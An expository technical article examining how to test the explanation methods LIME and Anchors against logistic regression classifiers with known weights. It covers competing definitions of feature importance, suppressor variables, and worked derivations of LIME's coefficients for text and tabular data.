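# Testing LIME and Anchors against a logistic regression with known feature weights

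## Why explanation methods are tested on a model that needs no explaining

LIME and Anchors are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as reviews or patient records into classes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and Anchors in 2018. Both methods treat the classifier as a black box, which means they feed it inputs, record its outputs and use nothing else. The term is often also used more loosely for a model that people can inspect but not understand. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a person may have the full code of a deep neural network, and even check individual coefficients, and still not understand how it made a particular prediction, because it has too many parameters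 and its architecture is too complicated. In place of that understanding, LIME and Anchors offer a local explanation, an account of why the model gave its output for one particular input, which need not hold for any other input.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives the example of a short restaurant review that a classifier labels positive. The review calls the menu and the food "great", the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". Anchors returns a small set of words, here "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". As long as those words stay in the text, the label nearly always stays positive (97% of the time in this example). LIME returns a number for each word, above zero if the word pushes the output towards "positive" and below zero if it pushes the other way.

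LIME is still a standard point of comparison ten years after its publication. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) propose two new algorithms for producing short linear explanations and benchmark them against LIME and a 2018 method called MAPLE, describing both as state-of-the-art baselines. Their algorithms beat LIME on a measure they call relevance, which is roughly how reliably the prediction stays the same across inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. They designed the algorithms to optimise this measure, which is legitimate, but the result leaves open which method describes the classifier more accurately.

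### The missing answer key

The classifier might depend on something other than "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", such as the word "menu", if reviews that mention a menu happened to be favourable in its training data. Most readers would still accept the list, because those four words make the review sound favourable to a person. The figure of 97% does not show which words the classifier used, because another set of words might do just as well. And for a complex classifier, nobody has a list of the true reasons to check the explanation against.

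This is a general problem in the field. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They list the lack of a ground truth among the main obstacles to evaluation, because establishing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation is meant to reveal. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) add that different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Checking which explanation best reproduces the model's outputs may not settle the disagreement, because, as they note, two explanations can do about equally well on that score and still give inconsistent accounts of what the model did.

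A correct explanation has to be true to the model, which is easy to confuse with being convincing or being true to the data. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also distinguish the truth about the model from the truth about the data. An explanation should name the features that influence the prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious pattern.

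Garreau and von Luxburg recount the case of a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients fastest. An explanation that lists asthma as lowering the predicted risk is faithful to the model, but a doctor would find it implausible, and it would be absurd as medical advice. As Dembinsky and colleagues describe, a person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model is flawed. A plausible but wrong explanation may be worse, since it can strengthen trust in a bad model.

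### A classifier that anyone can read

Logistic regression avoids the difficulty because its whole computation fits on one line. The model multiplies each feature of the input (a measurable property, such as whether a certain word occurs) by a fixed weight, and adds up the products together with a constant:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Here p is the probability of one class, the x's are the feature values and the w's are the weights. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of p to the other class's probability. Log-odds of zero mean the two classes are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean the class with probability p is more likely. If s is the sum on the right, then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

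A toy classifier of restaurant reviews makes this concrete. Let a, b and c be 1 if the words "delicious", "friendly" and "cheap" occur in the review, and 0 if they do not, and let the log-odds of a positive review be

log-odds = −1 + 3a + 2.5b + 2c

A review with none of the three words has log-odds of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so it is labelled "negative". With all three words, the log-odds are 6.5 and the probability is 0.998. The weights fully explain the increase, because "delicious" adds 3 to the log-odds, "friendly" 2.5 and "cheap" 2.

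Each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but not to the probability. The word "cheap" always adds 2 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 when it appears alone and only from 0.989 to 0.998 when the other two words are already there. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) therefore takes the log-odds as the quantity to explain. They split into one term for each feature, and the paper uses those terms as the true importance scores.

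Most experiments on text replace the zeros and ones with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) values. A word's TF-IDF value is the number of times it occurs in the document multiplied by a factor that grows with the word's rarity in the corpus used to fit the classifier. The word's contribution to the log-odds is its weight times its TF-IDF value, so a word with a large weight that occurs once may contribute less than one with a smaller weight that occurs four times.

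### The known-weight test

Once such a model is at hand, the test itself is simple.

1. Take a classifier with readable weights, here a logistic regression, and work out from the weights which features drove its output on a given input.
2. Run LIME or Anchors on the same input, with access to the classifier's outputs only, as though nobody could look inside.
3. Compare the explanation with the answer from step 1.

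The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists this procedure as the "White Box Check". Ribeiro and colleagues used it in their first experiment when they introduced LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one input, called these features the gold set, and counted how many of them LIME recovered. Lopardo and colleagues ask whether Anchors will highlight the words that we know for certain matter to a classifier.

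How to carry out the third step depends on what the method returns. LIME returns scores, so one can check whether they rank the features in the same order as the true contributions. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer a rank correlation for this, a number between −1 (the reverse order) and 1 (the same order). Anchors returns a set of words without scores, so the obvious comparison is with an equally long list of the words that contribute most. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) uses this comparison. Lopardo and Garreau had noticed that the two methods look alike to a user, since each highlights a few words of the document, and that it is easy to assume the highlighted words should roughly match. When they do not match, one cannot tell which method is at fault without an outside standard.

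### Why not ask people, or delete words

Two ways of checking an explanation are more familiar than the known-weight test, and their flaws account for much of its appeal.

One way to test an explanation method is to ask people to judge its explanations. Because this is slow and expensive, researchers who evaluate written explanations often show human judges only a small subset of them, as Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more serious problem. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. Human judges can assess plausibility instead.

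Studies that measure how well people perform with the help of explanations don't rely on opinions, but they are still open to this objection. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. That is decent evidence that LIME can be useful. But an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did.

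The other familiar check is the deletion test, which needs no people. Sun describes its two usual forms. Comprehensiveness measures whether the model's confidence falls when the tester removes the words highlighted by the explanation, and sufficiency measures whether the prediction stays the same when the tester keeps only those words. But removing key words from a review leaves text unlike a normal review. Lopardo and colleagues make the same point about replacing words with a fixed placeholder, which yields meaningless sentences that can fool a classifier. If the output then changes, the cause may be the loss of an important word or the strangeness of the text. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that in such cases testers cannot tell a failing model from a failing explanation.

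An output that does not change can be just as misleading. Suppose the toy classifier is given the review with all three words, and "delicious", the word with the largest weight, is deleted. The log-odds fall from 6.5 to 3.5 and the probability from 0.998 to 0.971, but the label stays "positive". Someone who looked only at the label would conclude that "delicious" had not contributed to it. Deleting only "friendly" or only "cheap" also leaves the label unchanged, so the same reasoning would imply that no word in the review matters.

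The known-weight test scores explanations against the classifier's weights, so the scoring no longer depends on deleting words. LIME and Anchors still remove words from the text and measure how the output changes, but the odd text this produces has no hidden effect on the classifier. If its features are plain TF-IDF values, removing a word sets one term of the sum to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

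Testing on a logistic regression also takes little compute. The model trains quickly, and calculating the correct explanation takes one multiplication per feature. Some deletion tests, by contrast, require retraining the model on a large altered dataset so that it isn't tested on kinds of input that were absent from its training data. Because their test needed so little compute, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues could compare three explanation methods across 20 datasets.

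The main attraction, though, is a definite right answer. Lopardo and Garreau write that in such a model "we can unambiguously rank words in a document by importance". "Unambiguously" is a little strong, because there is more than one reasonable way to turn a weight into an importance. But I think we can safely call logistic regression readable, because its weights and feature values are the entire computation, and anyone can confirm this by redoing the sum. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking readability on trust: researchers once regarded attention weights, the numbers with which some neural networks weigh parts of their input, as a built-in explanation, and later work cast doubt on this. Those weights, however, are only one part of a much longer computation.

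A failure on this test is easier to interpret than a pass. Garreau and von Luxburg ask how anyone could trust a method to explain a deep network's output on an image if it cannot explain a simple linear model. But LIME works by fitting a linear model, and a logistic regression is linear in its log-odds, so a good result may reflect that match more than LIME's ability to explain a real black box.

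## What the true importance of a feature is in a logistic regression

The known-weight test starts with someone working out, from the weights, which features drove the classifier's output on a given input. Two careful people could do this for the same logistic regression and the same input and still disagree, because "importance" can mean at least four things:

- The weight, w. This is how much the log-odds change when the feature goes up by one unit, and it is the same for every input.
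- The contribution, w·x, which is the weight times the feature's value in this input. It is the term that the feature adds to the sum.
- The contribution from a baseline, usually w·(x − mean), where the mean is the feature's average over some reference dataset. It is the difference between the actual log-odds and what they would be if this feature had its average value.
- The smallest sufficient set, which is the shortest list of features whose present values fix the predicted label, whatever values the other features take. A feature is either on the list or not.

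Suppose a feature has a weight of 1, a value of 5 and a mean of 5. Its contribution is 5, but its contribution measured from the mean is 0. It could therefore be the largest term in the sum and still make no difference compared with an average input. These numbers aren't enough to tell whether the feature belongs to the smallest sufficient set, because that also depends on the constant and all the other features.

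### Units and zero points

A feature's weight depends on its unit of measurement. If a model gives height a weight of 2 per metre, the same model needs a weight of 0.02 when height is recorded in centimetres. A height of 1.8 metres adds 3.6 to the log-odds either way, but the change of unit may move height from the top to the bottom of a list of features ordered by weight. Liu and Udell, in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, therefore use coefficient size as a measure of importance only when the features have been scaled.

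Changing the size of the unit doesn't change the contribution, but moving the scale's zero does. If the weight is 0.1 per degree, the contribution for a patient with a temperature of 38 °C is 3.8. In kelvin the same temperature is 311.15 and the contribution is about 31.1, but the constant w₀ falls by about 27.3, so every patient gets the same probability as before. Measured from a mean of 37 °C, the contribution is 0.1 on both scales, but it then depends on which group of patients the mean comes from. On a ward where the average temperature is 38 °C, the same patient's contribution is zero.

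The way researchers prepare their data can determine whether a feature's contribution is measured from zero or from the feature's mean, even if nobody chose that baseline deliberately. In their comparison on 20 datasets, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues define true importance as w·x, but by default they first standardise the numerical features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weight times the standardised value equals w·(x − mean) in the original units. Their scores for numerical features are therefore contributions measured from the mean, while their scores for categories, coded as zeros and ones, are measured from zero.

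### Which baseline

SHAP, a widely used explanation method, divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. For a linear model, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes, the SHAP value of a feature is exactly w·(x − mean). So two respectable definitions of the right answer are in use, and both add up to the log-odds. Writing m for the means:

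w₀ + Σ wⱼxⱼ = (w₀ + Σ wⱼmⱼ) + Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

The left side is the model as usually written. The right side starts from the log-odds of an average input and adds each feature's contribution relative to its mean.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that infinitely many sets of terms add up to the same score, and reply that w·x is the "only" decomposition that the model uses. This may correctly describe the multiplications that a particular program carries out. But all these decompositions define the same function, so LIME and Anchors cannot distinguish between them, because both methods only feed in inputs and record outputs.

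The ranking of the features can depend on whether we measure their contributions from zero, as w·x, or from the mean. Suppose "delicious" has a weight of 3 and occurs in 60% of reviews, and "cheap" has a weight of 2 and occurs in 10%. In a review with both words, w·x is 3 for "delicious" and 2 for "cheap". Measured from the mean, the contributions are 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and "cheap" ranks first because it is rarer. A review without "delicious" gets a contribution of 3 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.8 from that word, whereas w·x is zero for every absent word.

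Contributions measured from zero explain why a review scored differently from an empty one, while contributions measured from the mean explain why it scored differently from an average one. For text, the empty document is a natural comparison because an explanation that highlights words can only highlight words that are present. For blood pressure, the mean makes more sense because no living patient has a reading of zero.

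### The three-word model

The toy classifier of restaurant reviews has a constant of −1 and weights of 3 for "delicious", 2.5 for "friendly" and 2 for "cheap". It is small enough that we can list all its possible outputs.

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0.269 | negative |
| cheap | 1 | 0.731 | positive |
| friendly | 1.5 | 0.818 | positive |
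| delicious | 2 | 0.881 | positive |
| friendly, cheap | 3.5 | 0.971 | positive |
| delicious, cheap | 4 | 0.982 | positive |
| delicious, friendly | 4.5 | 0.989 | positive |
| all three | 6.5 | 0.998 | positive |

For the review with all three words, each word's contribution equals its weight, since every feature value is 1. "Delicious" ranks first by both measures, "friendly" second and "cheap" third. Any one of the three words is a smallest sufficient set. Even "cheap" alone keeps the log-odds at 1 or above, so the label stays "positive" whatever the values of the other two. A tester who marks down an explanation for naming "cheap" instead of "delicious" is ranking words by contribution, which the definition of a sufficient set doesn't require.

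In the review with none of the words, all three contributions are zero, so by that measure no feature matters. But adding any one of the words would flip the label from "negative" to "positive", so the smallest sufficient set contains all three features.

The smallest sufficient set also depends on the constant. If the constant were −4 instead of −1, every weight and contribution would stay the same. But one word would then leave the log-odds at −1 or lower, and any two words would bring them to at least 0.5, so the smallest sufficient set for the full review would have two words.

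### Log-odds, probability or label

Explanations of the same model can also differ in which output they explain. Of the three output columns in the table, only the log-odds are an exact sum of one term per word.

Probabilities don't add up in this way. Starting from the empty review, "delicious" alone raises the probability by 0.61, "friendly" alone by 0.55 and "cheap" alone by 0.46. Adding these to the initial 0.27 gives 1.89, which cannot be a probability. Removing each word separately from the full review gives a total that is too small. Removing "delicious" lowers the probability by 0.028, "friendly" by 0.016 and "cheap" by 0.009, about 0.05 in total, although the three words together raised it by 0.73. The words rank in the same order in both calculations, because the probability always rises with the log-odds. A test that compares only rankings is therefore less affected by this problem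 than one that compares scores.

For the label, even the order disappears. Whichever word comes first turns "negative" into "positive", and the words after it change nothing.

A tester should therefore have the method explain the same output that the answer key describes. LIME and SHAP can be applied to any function, so Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues matched the answer key by giving them the log-odds instead of the usual probability. Anchors explains the predicted label, which neither the weights nor the contributions fully explain.

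### A model that is wrong about its task

These measures are different ways to describe the model. A separate question is whether a feature's true importance should be defined by the model or by the data. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues illustrate this question with a logistic regression trained on the logical AND of two inputs, which is one if both inputs are one and zero otherwise. They report a weight of 0.422 for each feature and a constant of 0.69. For the input (1, 0), they give a probability of 0.75 and conclude that the first feature contributes 0.422 and the second contributes nothing.

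A model with these weights does not compute AND, because it labels all four inputs as one and only the label for (1, 1) is correct. The probability rises from 0.67 at (0, 0), where the log-odds are 0.69, to 0.82 at (1, 1). A missing minus sign is a likely cause. With a constant of −0.69, the same weights give probabilities of 0.33 at (0, 0), 0.43 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.54 at (1, 1), so all four labels are correct. But the probability of 0.75 in the paper matches the positive constant.

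Here are the four measures for the input (1, 0), assuming that each of the four inputs occurs equally often, so that both means are 0.5:

| Measure | First feature (value 1) | Second feature (value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Contribution | 0.422 | 0 |
| Contribution from the mean | 0.211 | −0.211 |
| In the smallest sufficient set, constant 0.69 | no | no |
| In the smallest sufficient set, constant −0.69 | no | yes |

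The model as printed labels every input one, so the smallest sufficient set for (1, 0) is empty. An explanation of this model should not say that the answer is zero because the second input is zero, although that is true of the AND data. The contributions of 0.422 and 0 are correct both for this model and for the version that does compute AND. They describe how the model arrives at its log-odds, not whether the resulting label is right.

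### Suppressor variables

In the AND example the model and the data come apart because the model is bad. They can also come apart when it is as good as possible. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a recording of brain activity with two channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up the disturbance alone:

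x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best linear model subtracts the second channel from the first, x₁ − x₂ = signal, so its weights are 1 and −1. Channel 2 gets as large a weight as channel 1, although by itself it carries no information about the target. It improves the prediction by cancelling the noise in channel 1, and statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Switching to another measure does not remove the difficulty. With a signal of 1 and noise of 4, the contributions are 5 and −4, and they stay the same when measured from the mean if signal and noise both average zero.

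The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example in the same paper, channel 1 averages 1.5 under one experimental condition and −1.5 under the other, while channel 2 averages zero under both. Alone, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 has one of 0.04. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier can reach a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2's weight is larger partly because the channel varies much less. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation reverses the order, but the result for channel 2 is still a little under half of that for channel 1.

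Neuroscientists often read a map of classifier weights as a map of where the brain performs a function. Haufe and colleagues, writing for them, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. They write that when two channels both have non-zero weights, we can only safely infer that at least one of them contains the signal.

To fix this, they replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, and call the result an activation pattern. In the first example, the output is the signal, which is independent of the noise, so channel 2 gets zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for a classification problem with two features and correlated noise.

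### Two answer keys for one classifier

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built a test around this objection in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. They generated 100 datasets of 8 by 8 pixel images in which the left half held all the information about the class and a disturbance covered the upper left and upper right corners. They trained logistic regressions on the images and explained the models with LIME, Anchors, SHAP and other methods. By their standard, anything a method highlighted in the right half was a mistake.

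LIME and Anchors both highlighted pixels there, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. LIME's median score levelled off at about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating informative from uninformative pixels. Anchors also did badly, only partly because it lists few features, according to the paper. The activation pattern scored close to 1.

But the classifiers' own weights also stood out in the upper right corner, so scoring LIME against those weights would have counted some of the same highlights as correct. The 0.6 figure therefore reflects both how LIME differs from the classifier and how the classifier differs from the paper's standard, and it cannot measure how well LIME describes a logistic regression.

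The authors explain why they prefer their standard with the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a good physiological marker whose normal level differs by sex. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor or that the model is untrustworthy.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) go further and question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a suppressor. If the heartbeat gets stronger, both channels rise together and the output stays the same. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple linear model without knowing how its training data was generated. They also object that the inventors of LIME never defined which features it should highlight, so importance came to mean whatever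 the algorithm highlighted.

This argument depends on what one holds fixed. A stronger heartbeat does not change the output, but a fault in channel 2 alone does. If that channel dropped to zero while the noise stayed at 4, the output would go from 1 to 5. A list of reasons without channel 2 could not explain this change or the original output, since channel 1 on its own gives 5. An explanation meant to be faithful to the model therefore has to include the suppressor. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the model's behaviour as their ground truth for similar reasons. Among the critics, Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to find and remove unused features.

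Users of SHAP have the same dispute, because the Shapley value requires an estimate of what the model would output if some features were unknown. The interventional version, which gives w·(x − mean), fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The observational version fills in values that are likely given the known features. Suppose a model's log-odds equal x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ with a weight of zero. The interventional version gives all the credit to x₁. The observational version splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂, because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output.

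*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two applications to real datasets that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the matter "a source of controversy". Haufe and colleagues list the observational version among the methods that can give credit to suppressors, so it does not do what the critics of weights want.

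A test of whether LIME and Anchors describe a classifier correctly should take its answer key from the model. A method that assigns no importance to a feature with a large weight and a large contribution has misdescribed the classifier, even if that feature is a suppressor. The objection still applies to how people use a correct explanation. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a relationship between sex and job performance in its training data, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. The weight could be the same in both cases, and only someone who knows how the features relate to each other can tell which it is.

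## What LIME reports for a linear or logistic model

LIME's scores are the coefficients of a surrogate, a small linear model that it fits to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. When the classifier is also linear, we can derive these coefficients and see which measure of importance they match. On text, they match the contribution measured from zero, apart from a factor shared by all words. On tables of numbers, they are closer to the contribution measured from the mean, but LIME first replaces each feature's value with a range of values, which can put two features in the wrong order or leave one of them out of the explanation.

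### From altered copies to coefficients

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues set out has four steps.

1. LIME makes altered copies of the input (5,000 by default).
2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the input.
4. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares and reports the coefficients.

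The fit in step 4 looks for the surrogate g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the copies z, where f(z) is the classifier's output on a copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. In place of z, the surrogate takes z′, a row of zeros and ones that records which parts of the original input the copy has kept. For text, a part is a word. For a table, a part is a feature, and the copy keeps it if its value stays in the same range as in the original.

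Two settings matter for a comparison with known weights: the number of words in the explanation and the output f. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to a fixed number of words so that people can read it. LIME picks those words with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the surrogate on those words alone. For a classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues set f to the probability of a class or a zero-or-one indicator of the label, not the log-odds.

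### Deleting words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how LIME's default version for text makes its copies of a document. If the document has d distinct words, LIME draws a whole number s uniformly from 1 to d for each copy, chooses s of the distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. The surrogate has one coefficient for each distinct word in the document, so words that the document doesn't contain get no score.

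The weight of a copy depends only on how many distinct words are missing:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

The kernel width ν sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as it loses words. At the default of 0.25, a copy that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50, and an empty copy has a weight of 0.0003.

In the three-word model, the log-odds of a positive review are −1 + 3a + 2.5b + 2c. The review with all three words has eight possible versions, including the full and empty ones. To simplify LIME's procedure and keep the arithmetic short, suppose that all eight are equally common and have the same weight. Each coefficient is then the average output of the four versions that contain the word minus the average output of the four that don't.

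| Output explained | "delicious" | "friendly" | "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Label (1 = positive) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When LIME explains the log-odds, it returns the classifier's true weights, except that a penalty on large coefficients in its default fit shrinks them slightly. Without the penalty, the surrogate fits exactly because it has the same form as the classifier. Any set of copies varied enough to separate the effects of the words would then give the same three coefficients, however LIME weights the copies.

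The three words get equal weights when LIME explains the label. All four versions with "cheap" are positive, as are three of the four without it, a difference of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The counts are the same for the other two words, so the tie comes from the label and is not an error in LIME.

When LIME explains the probability from any logistic regression whose features are plain zeros and ones, it ranks the features in the same order as the model's own coefficients. If a copy contains "delicious" but not "cheap", swapping one word for the other leaves the number of missing words unchanged, so LIME draws both copies equally often and gives them the same weight. The copy with "delicious" has the higher probability because that word has the larger coefficient in the model. Since this is true of every such pair, LIME's coefficient for "delicious" must also be higher, at least with many copies and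 no selection of words. This guarantees the order from most positive to most negative, but not the order by absolute size, which LIME usually uses to pick the words it displays.

The size of the coefficients is less informative. If the constant in the three-word model were 5 instead of −1, even the empty review would have a probability of 0.993, and all three coefficients for the probability would drop to about 0.002. The size of a coefficient is therefore not directly comparable between two reviews or two classifiers.

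### The text formula

Mardaoui and Garreau analyse classifiers that use normalised TF-IDF values. Normalisation divides all of a document's values by the same number, so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting a word makes this divisor smaller, which increases the values of all the remaining words. A model that is linear in the normalised values is therefore not linear in the presence or absence of words, so the surrogate cannot fit it exactly.

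Mardaoui and Garreau show that the coefficient of a word is nevertheless approximately

1.36 × weight × TF-IDF value

where the TF-IDF value is the normalised one in the original document. The factor 1.36 comes from the growth of the remaining values. When a given word stays in a copy, LIME has on average deleted words that account for about a third of the sum of squares. The word's normalised value is then larger by a factor of about 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. When two given words both stay, the average deleted share is about a quarter and the factor is 1/√(3/4), or 1.15. The least-squares fit combines the two as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

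The factor is the same for every word, so it does not change the order of the words or the ratios between their scores. For a linear text model, LIME therefore reports each word's contribution, measured from zero and multiplied by this factor. A tester who judged LIME against the weights alone would penalize some correct rankings.

The derivation makes three approximations: the kernel is so wide that all copies have equal weight, no single word dominates the document, and the document has many distinct words. To check the formula, Mardaoui and Garreau gave a linear model random weights and ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words. The coefficients agreed closely with the formula at the default kernel width, although the formula assumes a much wider one. At a width of 0.05, the agreement was worse and the formula overestimated the size of the coefficients.

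Words that the classifier ignores should get a score of zero. They do in the approximation for linear models, but Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove it in general for text, partly because LIME first draws the number of words to delete. Some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty, so words tend to stay or disappear together. If all copies have equal weight, two given words are both present in about a third of them, rather than the quarter expected if LIME deleted words independently. Because of this correlation, when an explanation shows only a few words, the refitted surrogate assigns part of the omitted words' effect to the words it keeps.

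### Cutting numbers into bins

Deleting a word has no obvious counterpart for a number such as blood pressure. Garreau and von Luxburg analyse LIME's default method for continuous features, which splits each feature at its quartiles into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. LIME's documentation also lists deciles, which give ten bins, and an entropy-based option.

To make a copy, LIME samples each feature separately. It picks one of the feature's four bins with equal probability, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The distribution's mean and spread come from the training data in that bin. The surrogate's feature is 1 if the copy's value lies in the same bin as the input's value, and 0 otherwise. The user therefore sees a score for a statement such as "blood pressure is between 120 and 135" rather than for blood pressure itself.

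LIME uses only the bin that each value falls in, so two patients whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the classifier gives them different probabilities. LIME also samples each feature independently when it generates the copies, which ignores any correlation between features. If height and weight rise together in the training data, LIME will still combine the shortest heights with the largest weights.

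LIME gives a copy that differs from the input in m features the weight exp(−m / (2ν²)), where ν is the width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features, so a copy that lies outside the input's bin on every feature still has a weight of 0.51. In the source file *lime tabular* the default is √d × 0.75, which would make that weight 0.41. Either way, the copies cover most of the range of the training data and the most distant ones still have substantial weight, so the explanation is less local than the name suggests. This is harmless for a linear model because its feature weights are the same everywhere.

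### The bin formula

For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient of a feature settles at

weight × (mean of the input's bin − average of the means of the other bins)

where the mean of a bin is the average of the values that LIME draws from it. They also prove that a feature which the model doesn't use gets zero. That result holds for any bounded function, so it covers the probability as well as the log-odds.

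The bin formula follows from how LIME makes the copies. We can split the copies into two groups by whether their value for the feature lies in the input's bin. LIME draws the features independently, so the other features add the same average amount to the output in both groups, and this amount cancels when we subtract one group's average output from the other's. This leaves the feature's weight times the difference between its average values in the two groups. The kernel width has no effect either, because leaving the input's bin lowers a copy's weight by the same factor whichever other bin the value lands in.

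With p bins, the same formula can be written as

weight × p/(p − 1) × (mean of the input's bin − average of all the bin means)

With quartile bins, the average of the bin means is roughly the feature's mean in the training data, so LIME's coefficient is about 4/3 of w·(x − mean), with x rounded to the mean of its bin. This is a coarse version of the contribution that SHAP reports for a linear model. Like that contribution, the coefficient doesn't change if the feature's zero point shifts, because the bins shift too. LIME's baseline is therefore close to the mean for tables, but zero for text. If a tester scores table explanations against w·x without centring the features on their means, part of the mismatch comes from w·x having a baseline of zero.

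The proofs assume that the number of copies is large, that LIME does not select features, and that the input lies within the range of the training data. They also assume that the fit is ordinary least squares, without LIME's default penalty on large coefficients, although Garreau and von Luxburg show that the penalty has almost no effect with 5,000 copies and a reasonable kernel width. The model's output must also be linear, so for a logistic regression the formula applies only if the tester gives LIME the log-odds.

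The last condition can change the sign of a score. Suppose a logistic regression has a single feature x, spread evenly from −10 to 10, and its log-odds are x − 5. With four bins, the average probabilities are about 0.00, 0.00, 0.14 and 0.86, if the copies fill each bin evenly. An input of 4 lies in the third bin. Its contribution is 4, whether measured from zero or from the mean, and LIME returns a coefficient of 3.33 for the log-odds. For the probability, LIME returns 0.14 minus the average of the other three, which is about −0.15. This score correctly describes the average probabilities, because the other bins include the one with nearly all the high probabilities, but it is negative for a feature with a positive weight and a positive value, which could not happen with the log-odds.

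### How rounding changes the order

The same evenly spread feature illustrates how the bin formula affects a linear output. LIME multiplies the feature's true weight by a number called the multiplier.

| Four bins | −10 to −5 | −5 to 0 | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the bin | −7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Multiplier | −10 | −3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |

The bin from 0 to 5 has a mean of 2.5, and the means of the other bins average (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = −0.83, so the difference is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. For the bin from 5 to 10, the difference is 7.5 − (−2.5) = 10.

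A model might have two such features, A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of 2. If A's value lies between 5 and 10 and B's between 0 and 5, LIME returns 10 for A and 6.67 for B. It ranks A first, although A has half the weight of B. The features' contributions can give the same order. At the centres of the bins, A contributes 1 × 7.5 = 7.5 and B contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5. Someone who expected LIME to rank features by weight would count this order as a mistake.

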